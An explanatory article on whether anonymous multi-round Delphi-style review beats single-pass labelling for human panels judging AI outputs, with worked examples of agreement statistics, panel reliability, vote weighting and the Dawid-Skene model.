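# Anonymous multi-round review for human panels that judge AI outputs

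## Single-pass labelling and the Delphi method

Anonymous multi-round review collects judgments from a group. Each member judges the same item privately, sees a summary of the others' answers, and then judges again, without learning who gave which answer. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 1950 to get usable estimates from experts who disagreed. People who rate AI outputs disagree too, especially about long or technical outputs, but they usually use single-pass labelling, in which each rater judges an item once, alone, and the researchers then combine the labels. Anonymous rounds might give better ratings of hard outputs, but they take longer, and the extra time could be used for more raters instead.

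### What raters of AI outputs do

In the most familiar labelling task, a rater reads a request and two responses from a model, then picks the better one by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a paper on the uncertainty in such choices, describes this as the standard approach to collecting human preferences.

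Other raters grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset of expert judgments on legal work, used both methods. Its 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices on AI outputs for 30 tasks. The researchers valued the time at $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company. The total was about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. Having such experts review each item a second time would add to this expense, so any procedure that requires it has to justify the extra spending.

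Raters can also mark specific errors. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI assistants handle private information, 599 raters read a scenario and two responses. They ticked a box for each response that leaked something sensitive or omitted something it should have included, chose the better response and explained their choice in writing. They saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after submitting these answers, so that it could not anchor their first judgment.

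Developers train models on these labels, often through a reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer and then scores another model's outputs during training. The raters who checked preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, could consult search engines and other AI models. The developers discarded pairs on which a rater could not decide. Discarding these pairs is a sensible way to keep noise out of training data, but it also removes some of the hard outputs, where a better rating procedure would help most.

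Human labels are also the standard for checking automated graders in benchmarks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects test scores, used them to test whether an AI judge could be trusted to mark answers right or wrong. Three undergraduates supplied 10,800 labels in total, each working for about six hours, or about six seconds per label. They rarely disagreed, and a majority vote settled the cases where they did. Six seconds may well be enough to compare a short answer with a known correct one, but it is too little time to check a treatment plan.

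People also audit how AI systems behave in particular roles. *LLM-REVal* (2025) studied AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers. Two people independently judged the 15 pairs of papers on which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured an AI-written paper over a human-written one. They did not know which paper was AI-written, and they reached only moderate agreement.

Single-pass labelling is the usual arrangement for all of this work. It is cheap, many raters can work at once, and no rater can talk another into a mistake. Its weakness is that anything a rater notices affects the result only through that rater's vote. The *PrivacyAlign* raters wrote explanations, but each made a single submission of six items, so none of them returned to an item after reading what another rater had noticed in it.

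### The Delphi method

RAND faced a version of this problem in its early work for the US Air Force. Its first Delphi experiment was about how many atomic bombs an attacker would need to cut a country's munitions output by a set amount. According to Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968), seven experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the country was the United States, the panel included four economists, and the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Brown writes that by the last questionnaire, the ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate had fallen from about 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

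The experiment did not appear in the open literature until 1962. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) then brought the method wide attention, and industry adopted it for technological forecasting. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), the heaviest users since the 1980s have been in medicine. Medical panels use the method to assess the quality of care, write clinical guidelines and choose which outcomes a trial should measure.

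Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* gives four defining features of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's answer. Early RAND papers list three because they treat the rounds as part of the feedback. RAND's researchers chose these features to avoid the problems of committees.

Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, cites studies in which a group's opinion followed whoever talked the most, and success in swaying the group did not correlate significantly with competence. On an anonymous written questionnaire, nobody can talk over anyone else, and readers cannot tell how senior the person making an argument is.

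People in meetings also hesitate to abandon a position they have taken in public. Repeated rounds give each panelist a scheduled chance to reconsider, and Rowe and Wright point out that anonymity lets panelists do so without losing face.

Controlled feedback reduces what Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, calls noise, meaning talk that serves individual or group interests and does little for the problem. Panelists never address one another directly. A facilitator collects their answers and sends back a summary, which may include the median (the middle answer when all are in order), the spread, and the arguments. This gives the facilitator a good deal of power. After the second questionnaire on one of Gordon and Helmer's panels, the experimenters decided that 10 of 49 items had reached a reasonable consensus, chose at their own discretion 17 of the other 39 for further rounds, and reworded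 some that seemed ambiguous.

The statistical summary reduces the pressure to conform. The group's answer is the median of the final judgments, so nobody has to give way for the exercise to end, and every member's view counts towards the result. Dalkey's 1967 paper treats a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome. Present-day practice leans further towards agreement. Khodyakov and colleagues describe the method as a way to develop consensus, and list consensus as one of the points at which a panel may stop. This matters for rating work because a panel that aims for agreement can reach it by wearing down the one member who is right.

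### One exercise, from first questionnaire to final median

In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) describes an example from the 1964 study, which had six panels, including one on automation. The experimenters approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Each panel went through four questionnaires, about two months apart. The automation panel was asked, among other things, in what year a machine would become available that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

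In the first round each panelist simply named a year. The answers were far apart, with the latest at 2100.

The second questionnaire gave panelists the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and let them revise their own. Anyone whose new answer fell outside that range had to explain why it was so much lower or higher than the rest. Helmer noticed that people without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answers and defend them.

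For the third round, the facilitators sent out the new median and range with a short digest of the reasons for extreme answers. Brown gives examples of such reasons from another item in the study, the world population in 2000. Panelists with low estimates cited the spread of birth control, while those with high estimates cited medical advances that would lower death rates. After reading the digest, the automation panel revised its answers again, and anyone still outside the middle half had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them.

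In the fourth round the panelists read these criticisms and gave their final estimates. The median was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2000. Over the four rounds the median moved much earlier and the range narrowed considerably.

Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had narrowed the range of estimates. Perhaps they had, but the procedure may also have contributed. Only panelists with outlying estimates had to justify them in writing, so a panelist with no firm view could save effort by moving towards the middle. On other items, Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had helped to narrow the range. On the machine item, the panel had converged on a period that turned out to be too early, since no such machine existed in 1990 or in 2000.

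Few later studies follow this pattern in full. Rowe and Wright explain that in the classical form, the first round is open and panelists propose the issues themselves. Most researchers start from fixed questions, add only one or two further rounds, and often feed back only an average. Fixed questions suit reviews of AI outputs, since the item to judge already exists. Leaving out the reasons is a bigger change, because panelists then learn that others disagree but not why.

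Three other procedures are easy to confuse with Delphi. In an ordinary meeting, people discuss the question openly and settle on a joint answer. The nominal group technique lets members talk first, then collects their final judgments privately. Real-time Delphi has no separate rounds, and panelists see the group's current results online and can change their answers at any time.

The Delphi method's long popularity is weak evidence that it works. In RAND's own experiments, anonymous feedback improved group estimates more often than not, but *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which RAND also published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

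### The treatment plan

In a hypothetical case, an AI system writes a treatment plan for a patient and gets one of the drug doses wrong. Five raters with medical training each read the plan once, alone, and mark it acceptable or unacceptable. Four find it sensible and mark it acceptable. The fifth notices the dose and marks it unacceptable. The plan passes by majority vote, four to one.

If the label is used in training, the plan becomes an example of good work. In a benchmark, an automated grader that catches the error loses a point for disagreeing with the human label. In an audit, the system gets a pass it did not earn.

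Suppose each rater has a one-in-five chance of catching an error of this kind, independently of the others. At least one member of a five-person panel will then notice the dose about 67% of the time, but a majority will notice it only about 6% of the time. The raters who notice the error will therefore nearly always be outvoted.

A Delphi panel would start from the same four-to-one split. The raters would then see the count, the reasons, or both, and judge the plan again. The panel could become unanimous in either of two ways. The other four might read the fifth rater's note about the dose, look the dose up, and change their labels. Or the fifth rater, on learning that everyone else found the plan acceptable, might decide that the objection was trivial and drop it.

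The question is whether anonymous multi-round review gives more reliable and more accurate ratings of hard AI outputs than single-pass labelling does for the same rater time. Reliability here means how closely a second, independent panel would reproduce the first panel's results. Accuracy means how close the judgments come to a correct answer known from another source, such as the drug's official dosing guidance. A result can be reliable but inaccurate. On the figures above, for example, a second panel of five would very probably make the same mistake and pass the plan.

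The condition about time changes the comparison. Suppose reading and judging the plan takes 10 minutes, writing a reason takes 2, and a second round takes 4. Each Delphi rater then spends 16 minutes and the panel of five spends 80, which is enough time for eight single-pass raters at 10 minutes each. A five-person Delphi panel should therefore be compared with an eight-person vote. The three extra votes would not help with the dosing error, because they would come mostly from people who also miss it. But they might well help more than a second round on items that most raters get right and where mistakes are random.

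## Agreement, reliability, accuracy and the causes of disagreement

A panel can be high in one of agreement, reliability and accuracy but low in another. Suppose nine raters answer yes-or-no questions about AI outputs, each rater is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on only 58% of the questions, but the majority will be right on about 90%.

Raters can also agree perfectly on a wrong label if they share a mistake, such as when all five miss the wrong dose in the treatment plan. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a subtler case from tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In some of these tests, another AI plays the customer. If the simulated customer behaves unlike real ones, raters can agree completely about how well the agent served it and still be wrong about how well the agent would serve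 people.

Raters can also disagree a good deal while their average barely changes from one panel to the next. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) asked crowd workers to rate how similar in meaning the words were in each of 353 pairs. They collected 13 ratings of each pair, then repeated the exercise. Agreement between the two runs was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

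### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters who label almost everything "acceptable" will agree most of the time, even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement two raters reached with the agreement they would reach if each handed out labels at random, in their usual proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

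Suppose two raters label the same 100 AI outputs.

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A: unacceptable | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 outputs. But each accepts 90% of the outputs, so by chance they would both say "acceptable" 81% of the time and both say "unacceptable" 1% of the time, for a total of 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. This low value seems fair, because at least one rater rejected 18 of the outputs and both rejected only 2 of those.

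If the same raters had agreed on 84 of 100 outputs but each had rejected 50, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report the same 84% agreement and kappa of 0.68 for two people who checked whether changes inside a model had restored its correct answers to factual questions. When the two used a five-level scale instead, kappa was 0.54. So kappa depends on how common each label is and how many labels there are, as well as on the raters. Serious errors in hard outputs may be rare, and a low kappa on a rare error is weak evidence that the raters were careless.

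Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two people label every item. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, who can change from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more general still:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can account for how far apart two labels are. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 then counts as a small disagreement and a 1 against a 5 as a large one. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of AI translation, human raters gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.69.

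An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the raters disagreed more than they would by chance. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) gives Krippendorff's own cut-offs, under which data are reliable from 0.80, tentative from 0.67 and unreliable below that. Many AI papers use a more lenient scale, by Landis and Koch, on which anything above 0.61 is "substantial" agreement, so a result of 0.63 can count as substantial in one paper and as too low to rely on in another. Caban objects that the Landis and Koch scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation.

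Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement figure. The survey deliberately covered known kinds of failure, so the proportion in the whole field may differ.

### From one rater to a panel

Kappa and alpha, which papers often call "inter-rater reliability", usually describe how well individual raters agree with each other. A developer who trains a model on the average of five scores needs to know how reliable the average is.

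For scores on a scale, researchers often start from the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error. The Spearman–Brown formula takes the reliability of one rater, r, and predicts the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

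If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five raters has a reliability of 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77, and the average of eight has about 0.84. On the example timings given earlier, a five-person Delphi panel takes as much rater time as eight single-pass raters. For items like these, the panel would therefore need a reliability above 0.84 to justify its second round.

The formula predicts well when its assumptions hold. When Wong and Paritosh gave it only two ratings of each word pair, its predictions closely tracked the measured reliability for up to 13 raters. However, it applies to averages, and they knew of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels. The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

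Averaging may take many raters to produce reliable scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Over all the factors, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, it would take 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80. The least reliable factor was whether a reply was clear about the AI's limits. One psychiatrist's ICC on that factor was 0.087, and it would take 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.80.

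### Agreement after discussion

Once raters have talked or seen one another's answers, their labels are no longer independent. If five people discuss an output and four adopt the first speaker's opinion, their five matching labels may carry little more information than one.

In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues describe three certified technologists who each sorted 1,920 half-minute recordings into sleep stages. The three were not unanimous on 29% of the recordings. They then met to discuss 30 of the disputed ones and became unanimous on all 30, although they were free to declare a case irresolvable.

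An agreement rate calculated at that point would be 100%. But the agreed labels had a kappa of only 0.54 with the earlier majority vote and 0.02 with one technologist's original labels, so discussion had clearly changed the results. It may well have improved them, but the study had no reference labels to check them against, and no second trio discussed the same recordings.

The same caution applies to the Delphi method. The bomb estimates of RAND's seven experts converged, but seven other experts might have converged on a different number.

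Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring agreement before anyone talks. In *MiraMind* (2025), a test of AI reasoning about mental health, two evaluators independently judged 100 pieces of reasoning and agreed on 83% to 92% of their labels, depending on the criterion. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. The percentages fairly describe how often the evaluators agreed before discussion, but they don't measure how repeatable the labels are after it.

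To measure that, researchers need a second panel that goes through the entire procedure without contact with the first. Wong and Paritosh define the reliability of combined ratings as chance-corrected agreement between independent repetitions. For a Delphi panel, researchers would compare the two panels' final results. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for search results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Each document's grade was the mean of ratings from at least three annotators, and these means correlated at 0.773 with the grades of a second, independent panel.

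A second panel cannot detect an error that both panels make. Detecting it requires a reference label, which is an answer treated as correct and obtained independently of both panels. Labels agreed on by a panel's own members cannot serve this purpose. *MiraMind* checked an automatic grader against labels that two evaluators had agreed on, which measures how closely the grader matches the evaluators but not whether they were right.

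### An experiment on agreement and accuracy

*On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment* (Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov, 2015) reports an experiment by researchers at the search company Yandex that measured both agreement and accuracy. In it, 98 people graded how well 192 web pages answered search queries, on a six-grade scale. Volunteers with expertise in each topic, from table tennis to medicine, had already graded the pages, and their grades were the reference labels.

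In the standard version, each person graded three pages alone, then met a partner who had graded the same pages. They discussed any differences, and a third participant decided if they could not agree. Everyone then moved on to new pages and a new partner, eight times in all. A participant could win by matching their partners' first grades most often or by matching the experts' grades most often.

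Each of the other five groups had one part of the arrangement changed. In the group that played only for agreement, two planted participants also hinted to the others that everyone should simply give the same grade.

| Group | Agreement before discussion | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy of final grades | Correlation between a person's agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 48% | 44% | 54% | 0.42 |
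| Playing only for agreement | 53% | 45% | 49% | 0.23 |
| No discussion | 39% | 42% | 42% | 0.64 |
| Experienced assessors | 62% | 52% | 54% | 0.47 |
| Three people per page | 46% | 45% | 53% | 0.72 |
| Expert referees | 42% | 42% | 52% | 0.36 |

In the standard version, discussion made newcomers' final grades about 10 percentage points more accurate than their first grades. Experienced assessors gained less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. They had started with the highest accuracy, so perhaps they had less to learn from one another.

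The group that played only for agreement agreed more than any other group of newcomers, but discussion did not significantly improve its accuracy. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to guess their partner's grade and had no reason to look for the right one. Megorskaya and colleagues concluded that this group made about as many mistakes as the standard group, but that partners agreed on more of them. The difference in agreement fell just short of statistical significance, but the result is still a plausible warning for any panel whose organisers reward consensus.

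The correlations are imprecise because each comes from only 16 to 18 people. The standard group's 0.42, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.75. The meetings also took time, and the experiment did not test whether using that time for extra independent votes would have improved accuracy as much. The partners met face to face, so the gains come from open discussion and may not carry over to anonymous notes.

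### Agreement rates for AI outputs in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report very different agreement rates for people judging AI outputs. Some of the variation comes from the task.

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers to general prompts without knowing which models had written them. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters compare 400 pairs of AI replies in dementia-care conversations.

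The largest of these studies, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether an AI's answer to a health question met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

| What people judged | Raters per item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in mental-health reasoning (*MiraMind*) | 2 | 83–92% raw agreement |
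| Factual answers, two labels (Davide and Collovà) | 2 | 84% raw agreement, kappa 0.68 |
| Medical answers against set criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas) | usually 2 | unanimous on 77.5% of cases |
| Translations, five-point scale (*M-GATE*) | 3 | alpha 0.69 |
| Better of two dementia-care replies (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | 3 | alpha 0.59 |
| Better of two general answers (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*) | 5 | alpha 0.47 |
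| Mental-health replies, eight factors (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 | alpha 0.15 |

The rows use different scales and statistics, and the raw percentages are not corrected for chance, so small differences between rows mean little. But the range is wide, and agreement tends to be higher when raters check something specific than when they judge a whole reply.

Mental health studies appear at both the high and low ends of the table, so the subject alone does not determine how well raters agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also found substantial agreement on AI replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Its raters applied criteria that the researchers had developed with clinicians. The three psychiatrists instead scored broad qualities such as empathy. They differed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations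 or support suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD, so their labels were least dependable for the dangerous cases.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, reported kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two large sets of preference labels. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, measured how often one rater's choice between two responses matched the most common choice of three others. The rate was 67.0% overall, 59.5% for open questions and 74.3% for reasoning about numbers, so raters agreed more on checkable tasks in these earlier results too. The tasks in the two studies differ too much from the recent ones to say whether agreement has improved.

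### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, traces its causes to the item, the task and the rater, and separates random variation from systematic differences. Splitting these into five more specific causes helps in judging what more rounds could do.

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, such as skimming past a dose or clicking the wrong box. Slips and changes of mind can be common even among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline condition, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A second round could catch many slips, since raters might notice them on rereading, even without feedback.

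Rereading does not help a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge. A rater may notice the dose but not know that it is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. A further round could settle the matter if another panelist knows this and can explain it. If nobody on the panel knows, the raters would have to look it up.

Vague instructions make people disagree even when they see the same facts. One rater takes "acceptable" to mean that the plan is safe to follow, while another takes it to mean that no better plan exists. More rounds may bring a panel to a shared interpretation, but a second panel could settle on the other. Agreement within each panel would then rise without any gain in reliability. Clearer instructions would take less work than more rounds and would also help with later items.

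Judges sometimes disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings. Unclear requests like this contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements they examined.

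The medical data are consistent with this. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases where the user's question involved no uncertainty, and in 28.0% of cases where it was unclear or left out relevant information. Where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, the figure was only 13.4%, perhaps because a good answer can say that the evidence is unsettled. Further rounds cannot supply a missing test result, but they can let the rater who noticed the gap point it out, so that the panel marks the item as undecidable or asks for the missing information.

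The last cause of disagreement is differing values. In interviews, the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and Expert C about cultural context. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for clarity about the AI's limits, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

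Another round could show A and C that they were using different rules, but it could not show that either was mistaken. If a rubric specified one of the two rules, they would probably give matching scores. They would still disagree about values, but the rubric's author would have decided which rule the scores follow.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreements reflect their professional philosophies more than measurement error. The evidence is good for this factor but weaker for the two harm factors, because the paper describes those scales inconsistently. In the methods section, a score of 5 is best on every factor, but in the results, a higher harm score means more harm. Expert C's high harm scores could therefore mean either little harm or a lot.

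Some answers reflect no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls these non-attitudes. A rater who has no preference between two responses picks one because the task requires a choice, and may well pick the other next week. Such raters have little reason to resist a group average, so a second round could produce a great deal of convergence without any real agreement.

The share of disagreement due to each cause is hard to estimate. In samples from the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, 38% and 44% of disagreements involved differences over length, and 14% and 24% involved errors in the responses. A disagreement could have several causes. But these were ordinary chatbot requests, and errors may matter more in difficult outputs, where they are harder to see.

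Even the large medical study left most of the disagreement unexplained. The clarity of the user's question accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and which physician was judging mattered little. Nearly all of the cases had only two raters, and no physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate inconsistency within a physician from lasting differences between physicians. The distinction matters because more independent raters would average out the inconsistency, while exchanging reasons might help more if the differences are lasting and someone can explain them.

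### Disagreement as information

Most labelling projects treat disagreement as error and remove it by voting or averaging. Supporters of perspectivism object that some disagreement is information about how people differ, and that a single label discards it.

The loss can carry over into AI systems. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often predicted a clear winner between two responses even when the human raters had split, and a chatbot trained with such a model learns to satisfy one side. Wan, Wang and colleagues recommend asking raters to explain their labels and to describe the experiences and beliefs behind them. Their position paper, *From Noise to Nuance* (2025), draws on 101 papers about subjective labelling.

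The broadest criticism of forced consensus comes from *The Consensus Trap*, a literature review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026). They began with 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed them to 346 in which labelling was a substantial topic. They argue that majority votes silence minority views, especially on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Different groups can judge such comments differently, so some researchers build models that keep the groups' answers separate.

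Munir and colleagues also object to using kappa and alpha to measure quality, because a project can raise either one by removing the raters who disagree. The comparison of general answers described above shows how this can happen. The researchers left out one of the six participants, who agreed with the others less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56), and reported an alpha of 0.47 for the remaining five. The agreement figures don't show whether the sixth person was careless or had a different idea of a good answer.

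This criticism applies to processes that have to end in one answer. Munir and colleagues still favour structured discussion in which raters give reasons, and cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where raters disagreed on up to 71% of the material and local experts had to talk through the context. The criticism would apply to a Delphi panel that keeps going until everyone agrees, but largely not to one that publishes its final spread of opinion along with the reasons.

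The review is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which favour papers already critical of single labels. Many of its examples are about toxicity, safety and identity, where people's values and experience plainly matter. The reviewers discussed disagreements about which papers to include until they reached consensus, which was sensible because each paper had to be either included or excluded.

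The main reply to perspectivism is that some tasks have a right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which hides an item's true label, from signal, which arises when a task calls on the rater's own beliefs and experience. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes. Researchers should fix noise but record and study signal. Tasks lie on a spectrum between the two.

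Raters can disagree about a treatment plan because some of them have made a mistake or because they have different values. If the plan exceeds the maximum dose in official guidance, the four raters who passed it have made a mistake, and their opinion shouldn't be preserved as a perspective. But informed people can disagree about whether a small chance of a longer life is worth months of side effects. A single "acceptable" label for the whole plan mixes these two questions. If raters answer them separately, the panel can aim for the correct answer on the dose and report the range of opinions on whether the treatment is worth the side effects.

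## Combining independent judgments without discussion

When a question has a right answer, such as whether a dose exceeds the official maximum, the simplest way to get a better label is to ask more people and combine their answers. To be worth using, multi-round review has to produce better labels than this method does with the same rater time. Most projects combine answers by majority vote, but statistical models can sometimes identify the right answer even when only a minority of raters chose it.

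### When more votes help

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for asking more people. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority of a larger group is then more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be.

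If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of seven 87%. An eighth rater does not improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. In the earlier example, a five-person Delphi panel takes as much rater time as eight single-pass raters, so the second round would have to raise the panel's accuracy from 84% to more than 87% to be worth the time.

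If voters are more often wrong than right, adding votes makes the result less likely to be correct. Each rater had a one-in-five chance of catching the wrong dose in the treatment plan, so going from five votes to eight lowers the chance that the panel votes correctly on it from about 6% to about 3%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that secret voting does not guarantee independence. People who never speak to one another may still have the same evidence, training and concepts, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. Errors may well be independent when the evidence and circumstances are held fixed, but in some cases these will be misleading and most voters will be wrong. Condorcet's two main conditions, independence and competence, are therefore rarely plausible together.

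### Weighting votes by accuracy

Majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same say. If the raters' accuracies are known, there is a better rule, which Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, trace to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1981. Each vote gets a weight equal to the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, p:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, since a coin flip would be as accurate. Raters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 get weights of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20.

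In the treatment-plan case, four raters accept the plan and one rejects it. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of containing a serious error before anyone votes, and each rater is equally accurate on good and bad plans. If the dissenter has an accuracy of 0.9 and the others 0.6, the dissenter's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.62. The weighted vote therefore rejects the plan, and the probability of a serious error is about 64%. If the other four have an accuracy of 0.7, their combined weight is 3.39 and the probability falls to about 23%. A better rater can therefore outvote four weaker ones, but only if the gap in accuracy is large.

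The starting odds matter as well. If only one plan in ten contains a serious error, the 64% falls to about 16%.

Purificato and colleagues used the same reasoning to work out when a simple majority vote is the best rule. For an odd number of equally accurate raters who make both kinds of mistake equally often, it is best whenever each label's share of the items is larger than the raters' error rate. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, for example, majority vote is best when between 20% and 80% of the outputs are bad. If only 10% are bad, an output that these raters vote against three to two still has a 69% chance of being fine. They also give a way to check the condition from estimated error rates, so a project can see whether a more complicated method could help before adopting one.

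### The Dawid-Skene model

Usually nobody knows how accurate the raters are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the raters' accuracy from the labels themselves. In their example, several doctors take a history from the same patient and record different things, and no record of the true history exists.

The model has three sets of unknowns: the true label of each item, how common each label is, and an error table for each rater, which gives the chance of each possible answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, the table reduces to how often the rater rejects bad plans and how often the rater rejects good ones.

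A program estimates all of these by alternating between two steps. It often starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. Suppose the majority rejects 20 of 100 plans, and one rater rejects 18 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. That rater's provisional table shows a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The program fills in such a table for every rater and counts how common each label is.

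In the second step, the program uses the tables to work out new labels, this time as probabilities. The probability of a label is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label were true. The labels of some plans will change, which changes the tables, so the program repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", is called expectation-maximisation (EM).

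*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose label 1, a third chooses label 2, and the model overrules the majority.

| | If the true label is 1 | If the true label is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that rater A answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that rater B answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that rater C answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
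| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |
| Probability | 11% | 89% |

Raters A and B often answer 1 when the truth is 2, so their votes for 1 are weak evidence. Rater C rarely answers 2 by mistake. Label 2 was also much more common to begin with. Under the model, 2 is therefore the likely truth.

Error tables are particularly useful for mistakes that people often miss. Suppose every rater catches 20% of dosing errors and wrongly rejects 2% of sound plans. A rejection is then ten times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one, while an acceptance is nearly as likely for a bad plan as for a good one. If half of all plans have a dosing error, a plan that one rater rejects and four accept has an 82% probability of having one, even though all five raters are equally accurate and a majority vote would pass the plan. If only one plan in ten has such an error, the probability is 33%, which is still a good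 reason to look up the dose.

The tables also let the model handle unusual raters. A rater who rejects 90% of plans regardless of quality gets no weight. A rater who is too strict can still be informative, because the model adjusts for the strictness. Even a rater who always gives the wrong answer is useful, since the model can reverse the answers.

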